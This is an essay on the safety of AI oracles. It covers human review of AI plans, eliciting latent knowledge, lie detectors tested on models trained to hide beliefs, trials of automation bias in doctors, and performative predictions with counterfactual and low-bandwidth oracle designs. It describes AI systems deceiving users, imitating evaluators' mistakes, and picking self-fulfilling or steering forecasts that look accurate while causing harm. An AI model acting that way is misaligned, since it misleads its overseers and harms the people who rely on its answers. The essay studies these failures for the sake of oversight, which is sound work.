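### The case for review

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a Rubik's Cube, and the same is true of many plans. An official who could never have designed a malaria campaign may see at once the fault in one that would drain wetlands the district needs.

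The official can also compare the plan with the next-best one, ask what it would do to the fisheries, show it to a hydrologist, and reject it. The official usually has time for these checks because the plan has no effect until somebody starts digging.

In a comment under Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Karnofsky described how people could check an AI's plan before carrying it out. His example was a workable approximation of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. The program would calculate the policy that best met a given criterion, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. It would print and answer by fixed rules, without choosing words for their effect on the reader, and would have no code for carrying out the policy. If the policy looked destructive, people would adjust the criterion and run the program again. They would carry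 out a policy only once it looked safe, and automate more of the process only after many good results. Karnofsky preferred this to working out a theory of safe AI in advance, because people could learn from experiments.

The fixed rules would stop the oracle from describing the drainage plan as "modern water management" to win approval. The cycle of reading, adjusting and rerunning resembles how Tao's team repaired AlphaEvolve's evaluators. But the cycle works only if readers can tell a destructive policy from a safe one.

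### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky thought the last line of Karnofsky's program, `report(best_plan)`, was hard to write, although it looks like the easiest. Suppose the chess computer Deep Blue reports that a player must move a pawn or lose the game, and the player asks why. The full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a numerical score, and nobody can read a tree that large. Or suppose an oracle reports a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. Readers can't verify that the protein will even fold into the shape the oracle predicts.

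The protein example is slightly dated because programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predict the shapes of many proteins, so a chemist could check the folding with separate software. But the right shape doesn't prove that the protein cures cancer, or that it does nothing else in the body. A chess player can safely follow advice without understanding it because a bad move can only lose the game.

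Yudkowsky expected other things to go wrong if designers tried the obvious repair of adding to the criterion a requirement that people understand the plan. In the malaria example, one sentence can explain why draining the wetlands would work, while the drug campaign needs doses by age and weight, a schedule of visits and instructions for side effects. If the office deducts points for every page that an official can't follow, the drainage plan gains a further advantage over the drug campaign.

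Designers also have to decide what makes an explanation good. If they reward accurate beliefs in the reader, the answer that drives Viliam_Bur's patient to suicide can score well, because its prediction comes true. If they reward good outcomes, the oracle may tell people a falsehood that leads them to act in ways the oracle scores as good. If they reward the reader's happiness, the search will favour answers that persuade people to take drugs. In each case, the reader's reaction becomes part of what the search optimizes.

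Karnofsky's fixed printing rules avoid this, because his program doesn't score the reader's reaction. Yudkowsky replied that such rules would be very hard to write. AIXI combines the predictions of a vast number of programs, which might represent the world as atoms, quantum fields or something stranger, so its designers wouldn't know what any part of the calculation referred to. He doubted that a program could explain such a plan without reasoning about which statements people would understand, though he called the idea "not unthinkable". He also admitted that he had made little progress on stating precisely what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions.

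Language models have weakened one part of this objection because they can easily explain plans in ordinary words. But a fluent explanation may not describe the calculation that produced the plan. Training on people's approval also makes the reader's reaction part of the criterion again.

### What a preview leaves out

Even an AI that honestly tries to point out a plan's drawbacks may not know which ones matter. In *Superintelligence 15*, Grace considers a genie that explains what it intends to do and listens to objections, but has a slightly wrong idea of what people value. A conversation is too short to cover more than a tiny part of the future, and the genie can point out a problem only if it suspects that people might care about it.

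The same applies to an oracle's report. If the oracle knows that the health officials would hate to lose their fish, and its criterion includes this, it will rank the drainage plan low. If it suspects that they might mind, it can mention the fish and let them decide. If it doesn't know that anyone cares about fish, it may describe the pumps in detail and never mention the fish. Grace concludes that a preview is useful only in the middle case, where the AI has noticed a possible objection but isn't sure of it.

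Eli, a forum user, designed a planning oracle around careful review and ran into the same difficulty. The oracle would turn a request into a goal, ask about anything unclear, and generate perhaps millions of plans, each with a simulation of how it would play out. A model of the user would rank the plans by how much the user would like them. People could explore simulations of the top-ranked plans at any timescale, with simple explanations and, if necessary, textbooks on the relevant science. The oracle would also point out the consequences most likely to upset them.

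One of the weaknesses Eli listed seems especially serious. The same model of the user ranks the plans and chooses the warnings. If it omits the office's concern for fish, it will rank the drainage plan too high and also fail to warn anyone about the fish. Eli thought large teams could reduce this risk by spending a very long time in the simulations, but they might still approve a moral catastrophe they couldn't recognize.

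Thorough review also takes time. Grace notes that it could become very slow if people had to understand every decision fully, and that closely supervised AIs might lose out to more autonomous ones. An office that spends a year studying each plan may come under pressure to cut its reviews to a week.

### Asking the oracle what it knows

A reader who can't see a fault can still ask the AI about it, but it's hard to get the AI to answer honestly when the reader can't check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) made this a research problem, usually shortened to ELK. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its predictions but that people can't see in its output.

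"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and a search algorithm looks for a sequence whose video they like. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the video. A sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera can still produce a video that looks perfect.

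The health office's count of recorded cases corresponds to the camera. Closing the clinics is like tampering with the camera, because it lowers the count while more people fall ill. An oracle that correctly predicts the fall in recorded cases probably represents the closed clinics and the untested patients somewhere in its calculation. The office wants to ask whether fewer people will be ill and get an answer that uses this information.

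Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter" to the prediction model and training it to answer questions. People can train it only on situations they understand well enough to know the right answer, and they hope that it will also answer honestly in harder ones. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- A *direct translator* turns what the model has worked out into human language. Asked whether closing the clinics will leave fewer people ill, it answers no.
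- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. It answers yes, because an official who saw only the records would believe that malaria had fallen.

Suppose the training set has 1,000 easy questions. If people label them all correctly, both reporters score 1,000, so the score doesn't favour the translator. If people make one predictable mistake, the translator scores 999, but the simulator copies the mistake and still scores 1,000. Careful labelling removes the simulator's advantage, but training could still produce the simulator.

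More cameras, or closer attention to the video, would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a stronger search might find a plan that fools all of the sensors. They would also rather not have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

### Where the problem stands now

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, or at least to understand clearly why the problem was hard. Their organization, the Alignment Research Center, held a competition for solutions in early 2022 and awarded $274,000 after receiving 197 proposals, but the problem remains open.

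Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a limit on what training can guarantee. They define an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable, so an honest AI can still be wrong. In one of their examples, an AI learns from an engineer's labels whether computer code is correct. It could learn to recognize correct code or to predict what the engineer would say, and the two would give different answers only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

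The first main result covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If an AI can learn to predict those mistakes, every AI that performs as well as possible under the feedback will imitate the evaluator instead of being honest. The second covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that treats all equally capable AIs alike may then still produce an imitator.

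The theorem doesn't establish how likely an imitator is. It covers training that depends only on the AI's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that also examine its internal workings. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, but an advanced AI might use concepts that have no human equivalent, which would make the problem harder.

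Methods that look inside models are not yet reliable either. For *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 models to hide something they believed. One believed its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating her sentences into French but denied knowing her gender when she asked. The model stated its belief in its written reasoning, so the researchers could confirm that its denial was a lie.

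Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three relied on the model's internal activity or on the probabilities it gave to words. Their median scores were 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt made a model lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the 13 trained models. The fourth detector, another AI that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, although they might help as one check among several.

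Models that give false answers can sometimes identify them when asked. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Chinese models, which their developers had trained to censor political topics, 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers, but when the researchers asked them to judge those answers, they could identify the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model could. No technique the researchers tried removed every falsehood. The researchers could also check the results because people already knew the facts, but the health office can't check a prediction about its own future this way.

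*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This would at least show the model that evaluators differ. But people can't provide examples from an ideal evaluator, so the method still depends on the model extending what it has learned to cases nobody can check.

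### Trials of experts with faulty advice

The best recent evidence on how well people catch faulty advice comes from medicine, because researchers can give doctors cases with known answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice against one's own evidence or judgement. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice for three of the six cases.

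Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The group with faulty advice also named the correct diagnosis as their first choice less often, in 76.1% of cases against 90.5%. That group's averages include the three cases in which its advice was sound. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, they lowered reasoning scores in those cases by about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

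Results from real clinics are more mixed. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined an assistant built on GPT-4o in 16 Kenyan clinics. Doctors reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115, or 7.8%. Clinicians fully adopted the advice in 25 of these cases and partly in 42. They didn't act on it in the other 48, but they may not have spotted the fault, because they made no changes in response to the assistant in 62% of all consultations. The assistant also fully removed a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 consultations. Follow-up reviews found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

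Doctors can also make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this with 13 Spanish family doctors and 260 simulated consultations. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. This difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the AI helped doctors include the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3% without it.

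The most encouraging results for human review come from a study of ear disease. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images themselves, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. After seeing the recommendation, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In the 499 cases where the AI disagreed with their first answer, they accepted 16 wrong recommendations and rejected at least 33 others in favor of a correct diagnosis, so they caught at least two-thirds of the AI's known errors. But they also rejected a lot of good advice. When they rejected a recommendation, their final diagnosis was right only 31.7% of the time.

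Forming an opinion first probably helped, because a wrong recommendation then contradicted something the clinician already believed. This may also explain why the 223 dermatologists in a study by Küper and colleagues relied little on AI and trusted correct advice more than incorrect advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* contrasts them with its own participants, mostly nurses, who accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported trusting them less.

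The studies measure different things, but they allow a rough comparison of how often people avoided following wrong advice:

| Readers | Wrong advice | Share not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in Kenya | Harmful recommendations in real consultations | 42% |
| Family doctors in Spain | Wrong suggestions in simulated consultations | 44% |
| Mostly nurses | Incorrect recommendations on written cases | 50% |
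| Clinicians judging ear images | Known errors that contradicted their first diagnosis | At least 67% |

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary hospital care that found no sign that physicians were simply copying an AI. Software could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. But the researchers hadn't planted any errors, so the trial doesn't show whether the physicians would have caught them.

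### What makes readers better at it?

Experience helps, but only partly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

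Asking the AI to explain itself seems to help very little. In an American study of patients with acute breathing problems, clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without AI. Systematically biased AI advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, according to McKnight's Senior Living, and by 9.1 points when the AI also gave explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, and that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. If the same holds for oracles, readers will be more likely to defer to a plan when they can't easily check it.

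Warnings work somewhat better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 93% of participants told that the AI could be wrong later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. But noticing that an AI makes errors is easier than identifying a particular one.

A more specific warning improved doctors' answers in a later trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating based on the opinions of three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of physicians who saw only the advice.

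The health office could use other models in the same way. One of them might know about the value of wetlands. But like Bostrom's several oracles, the models would be no help if they all shared the faulty criterion.

In one way, the doctors in these trials had an easier task than reviewers of an ambitious plan would, because they already knew the diseases and could have reached the right diagnosis themselves. Nobody has years of practice in judging plans that no human could have written. But the doctors had only minutes for each case, while a government could spend months on a plan and consult hundreds of specialists. The trials show that a qualified reader can miss a fault, but they didn't measure how well a long review by many specialists would do.

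### The risk over a hundred plans

Even a small chance of missing a fault adds up when people follow many plans. Suppose 5% of an oracle's plans contain a serious fault, readers catch 80% of those faults, and people carry out 90% of the plans that pass review. If following a faulty plan always causes a disaster, the chance of a disaster from one plan is:

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.009, or 0.9%

The chance of getting through 100 plans without a disaster is 0.991^100, or about 40%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 60%. The result depends heavily on how many faults readers catch:

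| Faults that readers catch | Chance of at least one disaster in 100 plans |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 95% | 20% |
| 99% | 4% |

The medical studies suggest catch rates closer to 50% than to 95%, but the other numbers are only illustrative. Most faults don't cause disasters. In the Kenyan clinics, harmful advice appeared in the final notes of 67 out of 1,469 consultations, or 4.6%. At that rate, any 100 consultations would almost certainly include at least one case, yet the follow-up reviews found that nobody had come to harm. The calculation applies to plans whose faults nobody can correct once the plan is under way, and an office that first tries a plan on a small scale may avoid many such plans.

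The calculation also assumes that the plans are independent, so that a fault in one, or a reader's failure to catch it, doesn't make the same thing more likely in another. But one bad criterion could spoil many plans at once. If the average fault rate stayed the same, disasters would then come in clusters, and the chance of at least one disaster in 100 plans would be lower than 60%. The catch rate might also fall, however, if a long run of good plans made readers less careful.

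A second reader can help a great deal if the two tend to miss different faults. If the second catches 80% of the faults that the first overlooks, only 4% get past both, and the chance of a disaster in 100 plans falls from 60% to about 16%. But a second official with the same training might overlook the same faults and add very little, so the office would probably do better to ask a fisherman.

Review is much less effective if most of the oracle's plans are harmful, as Bensinger expects for very ambitious goals. Suppose readers never refuse a good plan, catch 80% of harmful ones and keep requesting plans until one passes. If 5% of proposals are harmful, about 1% of the plans that pass will be harmful. If 99% of proposals are harmful, about 95% of the plans that pass will be harmful. To reduce that to 1%, readers would have to miss no more than about one harmful plan in 10,000.

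## Can an oracle that aims only at accuracy still change events?

Instead of asking for a plan, the health office could ask how many people will catch malaria next year and then make its own decisions. The oracle's criterion would then be accuracy. An oracle can satisfy this criterion perversely by making a self-fulfilling prediction, which comes true because people heard it and acted on it.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples from finance. If an oracle forecasts a share price, people will trade on the forecast, and their trades may move the price enough to make the forecast wrong. If a respected oracle predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and pull out, causing the bankruptcy.

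In a causal diagram of an oracle answering a question, arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the question to the answer, and another from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and react. The reward depends on whether the answer was correct, so the question, the answer and the state of the world each have an arrow to the reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a system can gain from influencing part of such a diagram only if a chain of arrows leads from that part to the reward. The state of the world has such an arrow, so the oracle can increase its reward by using its answer to change the world.

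### A forecast that ruins a bank

Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's forecast of whether a bank will fail this year. If the forecast is 10%, customers stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If it is 98%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 98%. Both forecasts are self-consistent, meaning each gives the true chance of failure once people have read it.

A common measure of accuracy is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. The expected loss weights each possible loss by its chance of occurring:

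| Forecast | Loss if the bank survives | Loss if it fails | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.33 |
| 98% | 3.91 | 0.02 | 0.02 × 3.91 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.10 |

An oracle that chooses between these forecasts for accuracy will publish 98% and ruin the bank. It will do this even if it has no aim of harming the bank, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a probable survival. If the 98% forecast led to failure only 80% of the time, its expected loss would be 0.80, and the oracle would publish 10% instead.

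As in the malaria example, C is the forecast's accuracy and V is its worth, here to the bank's customers. The 98% forecast has the higher C but a terrible V. This is a perverse instantiation because the oracle's answer created the danger the customers wanted to know about.

The oracle's record would show whether its forecasts were accurate, but not whether they caused the outcomes. If it gave each of 100 banks a 98% chance of failure and 98 failed, its forecasts would look excellent even if they had caused the failures. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, a 2025 paper, proves that forecasts can match the outcomes they shape and still have the highest expected loss. For example, a forecast of 50% that causes half of all banks to fail would have a loss of 0.69.

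### Performative prediction

Researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes the outcome it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues put this idea into mathematical form in 2020, but sociologists had already studied it. The best-known case is the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for pricing financial options. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), research by MacKenzie and Millo showed that the model "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved.

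A prediction can also make itself false. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that Covid-19 cases will rise. Policymakers respond with social distancing or vaccination, and the rise doesn't happen. There may then be no correct forecast to publish. If policymakers act whenever the forecast is above 50%, and their action always works, a forecast above 50% is wrong because they act, and a lower one is wrong because they don't.

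Perdomo and colleagues distinguished two standards for a performative prediction. A prediction is *stable* if no other would have been more accurate, given how people reacted to the one they heard. It is *optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each possible prediction is scored on the outcomes it would produce. Both bank forecasts are stable, but the 10% forecast can't be optimal, because the 98% forecast has a lower loss.

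Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether a better way of scoring could keep an oracle honest. Under a proper scoring rule, such as log loss, forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

Their main example is also a bank. If p is the published chance of a run on the bank, the actual chance is:

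p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent. Under log loss, 10% and 90% both have an expected loss of 0.33, while 60% does much worse. The oracle can score better than all three by exaggerating. If it publishes 97%, a run happens about 94% of the time and the expected loss falls to 0.25. If it exaggerates in the other direction and publishes about 5%, the expected loss is 0.30. The best-scoring forecast therefore overstates the danger of a run and also causes that danger.

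Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, when a forecast can influence the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never exactly honest, under fairly mild assumptions. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. For questions with two possible outcomes, they found scoring rules that make the error as small as the designer likes, but these rules are impractical because they penalize the same mistake vastly more at some probabilities than at others. For three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can do this in general.

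Perfect honesty wouldn't guarantee the bank's survival, because an honest oracle could publish either 10% or 90%, and either forecast would be accurate once published. Someone has to choose between them on grounds other than accuracy. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) leaves that choice to the software around its proposed predictor, Scientist AI. The software must use explicit criteria that people can audit.

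### Would training produce such an oracle?

Developers usually train forecasting models on past events, which a new forecast can't change, so the training doesn't directly reward a model for influencing anyone. Oesterheld and colleagues show that training which treats outcomes as fixed, and only moves the forecast towards them, tends to lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. This kind of training also doesn't select the most predictable future.

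An oracle that aims only at accuracy can still cause harm. Suppose the newspaper in the example retrains its model after each forecast to match how often bank runs occurred. If it starts with a forecast of 50%, runs happen 48% of the time, so the next forecast is 48%, and the forecasts gradually fall to 10%. If it starts at 70%, runs happen 72% of the time, and the forecasts climb to 90%. Nothing in the training favours a run, but after any starting forecast above 60%, runs end up happening nine times in ten.

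*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways a model could come to choose forecasts for their effects without being designed to. The model might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers might keep whichever models are most accurate, which favours those that make the world easier to predict. A model trained only on historical data might apply what it learned in a new way once it can influence the outcome. Finally, developers might build powerful models without using today's method of gradually adjusting their parameters.

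The second of these seems the most worrying for ordinary forecasting services, because it requires no unusual model. If a thousand newspapers each used a different oracle, and readers abandoned the less accurate ones, the oracles whose predictions had made banks fail by frightening their customers would survive, and their developers might never learn why the predictions had been so accurate.

Hudson also mentions an extreme version of the danger, in which a powerful oracle makes the whole world more predictable, and remarks that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". This would take an oracle with enormous influence that weighed the effects of its answers far beyond the question it was asked. None of the experiments comes close to that, but they do show that steering can appear in small models once training rewards it. Hudson trained models to predict the results of eight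 possible actions, and deliberately let the training signal include each forecast's effect on which action a simulated user chose. The models became very accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the user got worse results. Because Hudson built in the incentive, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would create it.

### Forecasts that guide a choice

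One way to avoid self-fulfilling predictions is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. For example, policymakers can ask how many Covid-19 cases there will be with social distancing and how many without it. If the forecast affects cases only through the decision about distancing, each answer stays correct whatever people do after reading it. Boeken and colleagues compare this to climate reports that predict temperatures under several air pollution scenarios.

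A health office might also use an oracle this way to compare plans, but doing so gives the oracle a new way to influence events. Hudson explains this with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), adapted here to the health office. Suppose one malaria campaign has a 50% chance of success, another has a 25% chance, and the office will launch whichever has the higher forecast. If the oracle reports both chances accurately, the office launches the better campaign, and the oracle's expected log loss is 0.69. If the oracle reports 20% for the better campaign and 25% for the other, the office launches the worse one. That campaign's result is easier to predict, so the expected loss falls to 0.56.

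The false forecast never counts against the oracle, because the office doesn't try the campaign it concerns. The office sees only that the other campaign succeeds about as often as the oracle predicted, so the oracle's record looks flawless. Yet an oracle that aims only to be right has halved the district's chance of success.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't reliably prevent such errors across all the ways in which a forecast might affect a decision. They offer two alternatives:

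- The office can reward the oracle for how well the chosen campaign turns out, with a bonus for accuracy that is too small to change the choice. The oracle then gains by helping the office choose well. But the office has to put a number on every result, including the loss of its wetlands, which is the same problem it had when it wrote a criterion for plans.
- The office can subtract from the oracle's loss an estimate of how unpredictable the outcome was. In the first bank example, this would bring the expected loss of both self-consistent forecasts to zero, so the oracle would gain nothing by ruining the bank. It would gain nothing by saving it either. The method also needs at least two observed outcomes for each decision that people take, and a bank usually fails only once.

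Hudson instead proposes a competition between two oracles, in which each oracle's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's. Steering the office towards an easy prediction helps both equally, so neither gains. For each campaign, the office believes the more favourable of the two forecasts. If one oracle reports 20% for the better campaign, the other can report the true 50%, and the office will launch that campaign. The honest oracle's expected loss is 0.69 and the dishonest one's is 0.92, so the honest oracle has the higher expected score.

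In Hudson's experiments, this kind of training prevented models from steering the user and reduced steering in models that had already learned it. The proofs assume that every oracle knows the true probabilities, which real oracles won't. Still, the approach is more practical than rewarding good results because nobody has to write down what the office values. The office only has to compare honest forecasts, though it can still choose badly if they leave out the wells and the fish.

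### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a design that breaks the link between influence and reward. They call it a counterfactual oracle, because it predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. It works as follows:

1. A user asks about something that a machine can measure later, such as whether a bank fails within a year.
2. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody has yet seen.
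3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. The chance of hiding it might be 1%.
4. If the draw doesn't hide the answer, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. Only then does the user read the answer.
5. If the draw does hide the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where F is the real outcome, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. I equals 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if somebody reads it. The oracle has no information about which will happen, so it scores best by answering as if nobody will read its answer.

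Everitt and colleagues use a diagram to show why the oracle can't increase its reward by changing the world through its answer. If people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads from the state of the world to the reward. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, and in that case no arrow leads from the answer to the state of the world.

Suppose the first bank would fail 10% of the time if nobody published a forecast. The counterfactual oracle's best answer is 10%, which has an expected loss of 0.33 on the occasions when the forecast is hidden. An answer of 98% would have an expected loss of 3.52, because customers who never saw it could not panic and make it come true. The newspaper prints 10%, customers stay calm, and the bank probably survives.

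The design also helps with self-defeating predictions. A counterfactual oracle can forecast how many Covid-19 cases there would be if policymakers didn't see its forecast. Policymakers can then act on the forecast and prevent the cases without making it wrong, since it described what would happen without the warning.

### What the design costs

A counterfactual oracle's answer can be wrong if people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Each company had a fixed profit if nobody saw the prediction, but if people saw it, the profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 when people saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

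A counterfactual oracle has no reason to choose an answer for its effect, but publishing the answer still affects people. If a bank would have a 70% chance of failing without any forecast, the oracle will report 70%, and a newspaper that prints this figure may cause the bank to fail.

Users must also give up some answers. If the system hides 1% of them, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 results. Users who lose an answer can't ask a second oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the first oracle might expect this and predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. This could again be self-fulfilling.

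The most serious limit for planning is that the automatic system has to observe a result. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. Unless doctors test the treatment when the oracle's answer stays hidden, the oracle has no incentive to answer well. A drug trial could meet this condition, but the health office would sometimes have to drain its wetlands without having read the forecast.

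### Why it doesn't repair a bad plan

If the office asks a counterfactual oracle for a malaria plan instead of a forecast, there is no result to measure, because the oracle is scored only when nobody reads the plan and so nobody carries it out. The designers could simulate the plan on a computer and score it by the predicted fall in recorded cases, but draining every wetland would still score 92 and come first.

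The design would prevent one of the earlier failures. An oracle that scores its plans by how readers will react may describe the drainage scheme as "modern water management" to win approval. A counterfactual oracle gains nothing from that description, because nobody reads its answer when it can earn a reward. The office would receive an accurate description of the scheme, but the scheme would be just as harmful, because the malaria criterion still leaves out the harm done by the plan.

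The same applies if the office writes the plans itself and uses the oracle only to predict recorded cases. The oracle would correctly predict that draining the wetlands would cut recorded cases by 92%. If the office then chose the plan with the largest predicted fall, it would make the same mistake as the planning oracle, even though the forecasts were accurate.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only pick an answer from a list that people have checked in advance. The list might contain just "yes" and "no". Each reward depends on a single answer, so the oracle gains nothing by giving a series of answers that together produce some later result.

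People read this oracle's answers before it receives its reward, so it can still make self-fulfilling predictions. If the newspaper allows only "the bank will fail" and "the bank will survive", customers might react to them as they did to 98% and 10%. The oracle would then be right 98% of the time if it predicted failure and 90% if it predicted survival, so it would predict failure. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking questions where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely. They recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not people hear it.

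The short list offers more protection when the oracle proposes plans. If the health office lists only bed nets and the drug campaign, the oracle can't propose draining the wetlands, however well that would score. But it also can't propose a better plan that the office hasn't thought of. The office also has to check combinations, because two answers can be safe separately and harmful together. For example, an oracle that picks a drug from one approved list and a dose from another could choose a poisonous dose of that drug.

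Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a way to reward an oracle for choices that are hard to score in advance. A funder looking for a promising research project could fund both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random from the list, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder can judge this after seeing both results, without having written a formula for success. The health office could do the same with two villages, using the oracle's plan in one and a random plan from the list in the other. If the oracle's plan reduced recorded cases but dried up the wells, the office could mark the plan down for that, even though nobody had thought to mention the wells at the start.

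## Is an oracle safer than a genie or a sovereign?

Suppose the health office gives its faulty criterion, the largest fall in recorded malaria cases, to three AI systems that search for plans equally well. All three choose to drain every wetland, and they differ only in what they do with that plan. The oracle reports it, the genie carries it out on command, and the sovereign, which has a standing mandate to keep recorded cases low, carries it out without waiting for a command.

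| | Oracle | Genie | Sovereign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can notice the fault first | Officials who read the plan | The user, if the genie gives a preview | Residents, once work has begun |
| Can the work stop halfway? | Yes, if the workers stop | Yes, if the genie obeys a stop command | Only if its makers allowed for it |
| Speed and reach | Limited by budgets, contracts and labour | Limited by its machines, one command at a time | Limited by its machines, with no pause between projects |
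| Whose intentions count | The operator's | The operator's | Its makers' |
| Who answers for side effects | Those who approved the plan | The user and the makers | The makers |

An oracle can be safer than a genie because people carry out its plan more slowly, which gives harm time to show. Suppose the district has 30 wetlands, and wells run dry two months after the nearest wetland is drained. Contractors who drain one wetland a month will have drained two or three by the time the first villagers complain. A genie with enough machines could drain all 30 in a week, before anyone complained. The oracle loses this advantage when a plan needs little human labour. A computer program, for example, runs equally fast whether a person or an AI starts it.

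It is also easier to tell who is responsible for carrying out an oracle's plan, because somebody had to approve it. But that protects the district only if the official who approved the plan could have foreseen that the wells would run dry.

### Why Bostrom leaves the ranking open

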